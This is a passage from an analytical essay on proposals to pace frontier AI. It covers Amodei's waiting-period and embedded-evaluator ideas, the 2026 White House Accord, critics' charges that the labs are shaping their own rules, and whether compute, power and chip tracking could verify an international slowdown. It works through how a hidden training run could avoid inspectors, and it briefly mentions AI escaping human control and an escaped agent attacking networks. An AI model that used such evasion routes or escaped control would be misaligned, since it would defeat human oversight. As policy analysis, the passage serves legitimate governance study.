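The speed limit is the most specific proposal. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) observed in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* that Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily but will wait only 14 days. The difference reflects the problem the employees described, which is that a company that waits alone falls behind. A law would delay its American competitors as well.

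This rule also shows why Amodei wants evaluators inside the company, where they could see which models its researchers were using.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. That is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from a coordinated slowdown, so the delay matters more as an example than for how much it slows development.

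Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he adds that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness.

### The White House Accord

Between Amodei's two essays, six American companies promised the White House that they would accept outside auditing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

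The companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a looser commitment than Amodei's, since an auditor can work from occasional visits and selected documents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves".

Firmer oversight may follow. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was also considering turning the Accord into binding regulation.

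### Musk, Suleyman, Meta and the Chinese labs

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause and founded an AI company the same year. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, he asked for a "third-party referee" that could observe the leading companies and sound the alarm. He did not want it to start out with the power to stop them. In September 2026 he responded favorably to Amodei's plan.

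Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has emphasized shared knowledge more. In October 2023, he and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a body like the IPCC, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Such a panel could tell governments what AI can do but would have no authority to inspect anyone.

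None of the heads of the leading Chinese labs appears to have made a comparable proposal or replied publicly to Hassabis's. The closest step came in 2024, when Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, joined Western labs at a summit in Seoul in signing safety commitments that mention outside evaluation "as appropriate". The Chinese executives' silence is hard to interpret, because they have less freedom than Altman or Amodei to propose foreign policy. But it means that the calls for international inspection come almost entirely from Western labs.

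Meta's leaders have disagreed with each other. According to Open Magazine, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said at the signing of the Accord that companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. In these remarks he supported domestic audits but did not mention an international body. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, opposed regulating AI research at all. In 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

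### The charge that companies are writing their own rules

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. He wrote that it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was damaging startups by encouraging state regulation. Amodei replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Hassabis's plan similarly exempts any model below the frontier.

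These exemptions answer the charge for small companies, but not for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would face tests and waiting periods that the incumbents did not face on their way up. Still, a waiting period hurts the leading company most because it has a lead to lose, and Anthropic was arguably the leader when Amodei proposed one.

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in the company's way (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines.

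Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. In his view, if Anthropic's investors fund salaries that match the company's, the evaluators depend on the company they are judging. But evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the likely result is something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

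Amodei replies that he wants the government to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, as he wrote in the first essay and again in Part 2. Anthropic concedes Karpf's point about money by saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Hassabis would rely on a board with an independent majority and on secret tests, though the labs would still pay for both.

These answers would address much of Karpf's objection if Congress acted on them, but until then Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. His main complaint would also remain, because the companies would still have drafted the system used to judge them. Karpf would rather start with existing regulators. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

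## Do these leaders think inspection could work, and does the evidence support them?

The leaders' doubts about international inspection are more about governments than inspectors. Hassabis mainly expects countries to struggle to agree. Altman has been hopeful about the checks but hasn't explained them. Amodei doubts that China would join an agreement or that outsiders could tell whether it was complying.

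### What Hassabis, Altman and Amodei expect

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a statement on AI safety that critics already considered toothless. That week Hassabis told Axios that rules for AI had to be international, but that agreeing on them seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He pointed to climate policy, where he saw countries cooperating less than before. In June he said at a London festival that meaningful regulation required international cooperation, which looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*.

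These are political doubts. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would back a pause if everyone joined, but he was answering a question premised on such an agreement and on some way of checking that everyone had stopped.

Altman and his co-founders were hopeful in 2023 about tracking compute and energy. More recently, Altman has worried that OpenAI could fall behind while it waits for others to coordinate, which is also a political concern.

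Amodei has been the most explicit of the three. He has warned that authoritarian governments' compliance would be hard to verify. In September 2026 he also wrote that any slowdown by democracies without those governments should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, as quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He argued that if democracies slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could come to dominate them militarily.

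Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead consists of. A country can have the best model and still trail in robotics, manufacturing or cyber defense. This makes Amodei's rule hard to apply, because companies cannot slow down by the length of their lead without knowing how long it is. To measure it, they would need some of the information about Chinese labs that an inspector would seek.

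On 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on X six days later that the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low", "but we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) gives the condition as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. This condition helps reconcile the two statements, because one of Amodei's reasons for calling a pause undesirable was that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a freeze that bound China would remove that reason.

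He also doubts that such a freeze would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists the measures he prefers: national regulation, controls on chip exports, faster adoption of safeguards, and limits on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures don't require inspectors in China, and he thinks China might also restrain itself, because AI threatens the Communist Party too.

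Amodei hopes this approach would gain one or two extra years for safety research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If they are right, most of Amodei's extra time would have to come from slowing China down, so his plan depends heavily on export controls.

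The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that a pause would require labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to be able to "verify that the others have actually stopped". Anthropic cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the US and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. It said such regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long."

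"Decades" is fair if it includes the spy satellites and earlier treaties that prepared the way for the INF Treaty. The INF negotiations took about six years, and inspections began within months of the treaty's entry into force. Even six years would be far too long for Amodei, who fears that AI agents could cause a catastrophe within a year.

### How much power would a hidden project need?

A rough calculation can test the founders' hope of tracking compute and energy. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked American order, on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that.

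10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, the run needs about 40 megawatts. That is roughly the average demand of 34,000 American homes, and a grid operator would notice a new customer of that size. But it is only about 4% of the 946-megawatt capacity of Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data center in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. A company could therefore run the project inside a known site, and inspectors could not distinguish it from ordinary work using satellite images or electricity readings.

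Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold, so they would have been even less conspicuous. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who disclosed this, added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Those errors suggest that training would be hard to monitor from outside.

The task also gets harder each year as algorithmic efficiency improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The table applies both rates to the run above, keeping the model's capability and the 100 days fixed.

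| Years from now | Chips, 3× a year | Power, 3× a year | Chips, 6× a year | Power, 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 40 MW | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 9,600 | 14 MW | 4,800 | 7 MW |
| 2 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.5 MW | 130 | 0.2 MW |

These figures assume that both rates continue for three years, which may not happen. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would lower the power needed. But the calculation covers a single successful run, and a real project also uses compute on experiments and failures. A group that had stolen another lab's methods could skip much of that extra work.

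The table also describes a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. In three years the leading labs would presumably be far ahead of it, so the hidden project in the bottom row matters little if the danger comes from being behind a rival. But if the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen or to escape human control, that project is as dangerous as one using 10²⁶ FLOP today and much harder to find.

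The founders' "some hope" was therefore reasonable for the largest projects of the next year or so, but it is a poor basis for a permanent agency unless that agency can also track the chips.

### A treaty that tracks the chips

Chips are easier to track than electricity. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory, along with who bought it and where it went. Inspectors could then visit the site and count the chips.

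In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, designed a treaty along these lines. The United States and China would lead it. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility.

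The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the compute in the example above and less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size takes about 290 chips for 100 days and draws 0.4 megawatts. That would be hard to notice on the grid, so the treaty depends on finding the hardware.

A single cluster of 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so the cap does slow a lone violator down. But eighteen such clusters could finish a banned run in 100 days if they could exchange data fast enough. Their chips would cost about $9 million, which a government could easily afford. To catch this, inspectors would have to notice that the small, legal clusters were working together.

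Registering new chips would not be enough either, because buyers already have millions of older ones. The coalition would look for these through suppliers' records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power consumption data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect site at short notice. Scher and colleagues reject letting owners volunteer their chips for monitoring, because each side would assume the other was hiding some.

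Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. The treaty would at first give them continuing physical access to data centers so they could tell whether each one was training a new model or running an existing one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if on-site inspectors could question staff and examine hardware, starting a secret training run would be as hard as taking off from a runway unnoticed. That is plausible where inspectors are present, but on-site inspection does not help with sites they don't know about.

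Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say that the political will and a reliable way to check chips remotely are both missing. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could reduce the need for visits, but the coalition would still have to develop them, and an owner whose chips were in an unknown location could refuse to install the necessary software.

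The 2025 review *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reaches a similar conclusion about the technology. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several layers at once, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. Until they do, verification would have to rely more on human inspectors, who don't depend on new inventions.

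Rival governments could start developing the missing verification technology before they agree on any limits. American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies AI verification as a promising subject for joint research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* connects this research with the AI employees' petition of July 2026.

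The harder part of the treaty is its ban on research that makes frontier AI more capable. Scher and colleagues include it because better algorithms steadily lower the compute a dangerous model needs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. They concede that such a ban is normally a bad idea, but argue that without it inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at a threefold gain per year.

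Hassabis, Altman and Amodei have not asked for a ban on this research, which their companies are in business to do. Amodei has proposed that a company wait before using a new model to build the next one, which would slow some of the research. The most detailed case that verification could work therefore depends on a restriction the leaders have not accepted. Their own plans would allow the task in the table to get harder every year.

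### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear material also has lawful uses, so nuclear inspectors have to tell peaceful work from dangerous work too, but they can do much of this with instruments. A detector can measure how enriched uranium is, and environmental samples can reveal work that ended years ago. AI chips, however, can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, and an inspector who examines them a month later will find no trace of either unless someone kept trustworthy logs.

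A bigger difference is that models can be copied. If a state diverts 8 kg of plutonium, an accountant can find the shortfall in its stocks, but stealing a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief also needs far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it. Safeguards on training would not cover such a copy, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

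AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because very few countries can make advanced chips, while many have uranium deposits. That advantage may shrink, since China is building its own chip industry and American export controls give it a strong reason to do so quickly.

The IAEA's own record is also a reason for some caution. Its inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared program. In 1992 the agency's measurements indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but the agency failed to stop the country from developing a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006. Some inspectors returned in 2007, but the country expelled them again in 2009, and the agency has had no access since.

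An AI agency could fail in the same two ways, with less time to recover. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test nearly four years after it expelled inspectors. A government that expelled AI inspectors from a large data center would already have the chips, and at the scale in the example it could finish a training run in about three months.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned against expecting an AI treaty but hoped the meeting could open a discussion of pacing. The two governments then set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White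 House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither announcement mentions inspection, shared testing or any limit on development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet again by November.

Amodei welcomed the incident channel. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese network and Beijing mistook it for an American operation. But each government would decide for itself what to report. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites until they signed the INF Treaty 24 years later.

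Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with shared interest, though without defining it. An inspection agreement would first need a definition, because inspectors have to know what to look for. Just before the meeting, the US had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

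Amodei wants to combine talks with chip controls. The controls would make inspection in China easier to carry out, since there would be fewer chips to find, but they also make it harder to negotiate. China's state-backed *Global Times* called his September essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb Chinese AI, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) reported. A government that believes this is likely to see foreign inspectors as spies. Controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from a registry.

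American politics is an obstacle too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) named competition, the profit motive and resistance from Trump as barriers to a coordinated slowdown. The Accord that Trump signed two weeks later did not commit the United States to admitting foreign inspectors, and China would be very unlikely to accept them if the United States did not.

The evidence supports Hassabis's judgment that the politics are very difficult and Amodei's low expectations of China joining a pause. Amodei is less pessimistic about narrower agreements. In a CBS interview that Shultz describes, he said the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons for terrorism. Such a treaty could survive with little inspection, because neither government wants terrorists to have those weapons. A limit on frontier training would be much harder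 to maintain without inspectors, because each government would gain by breaking it if the other complied.
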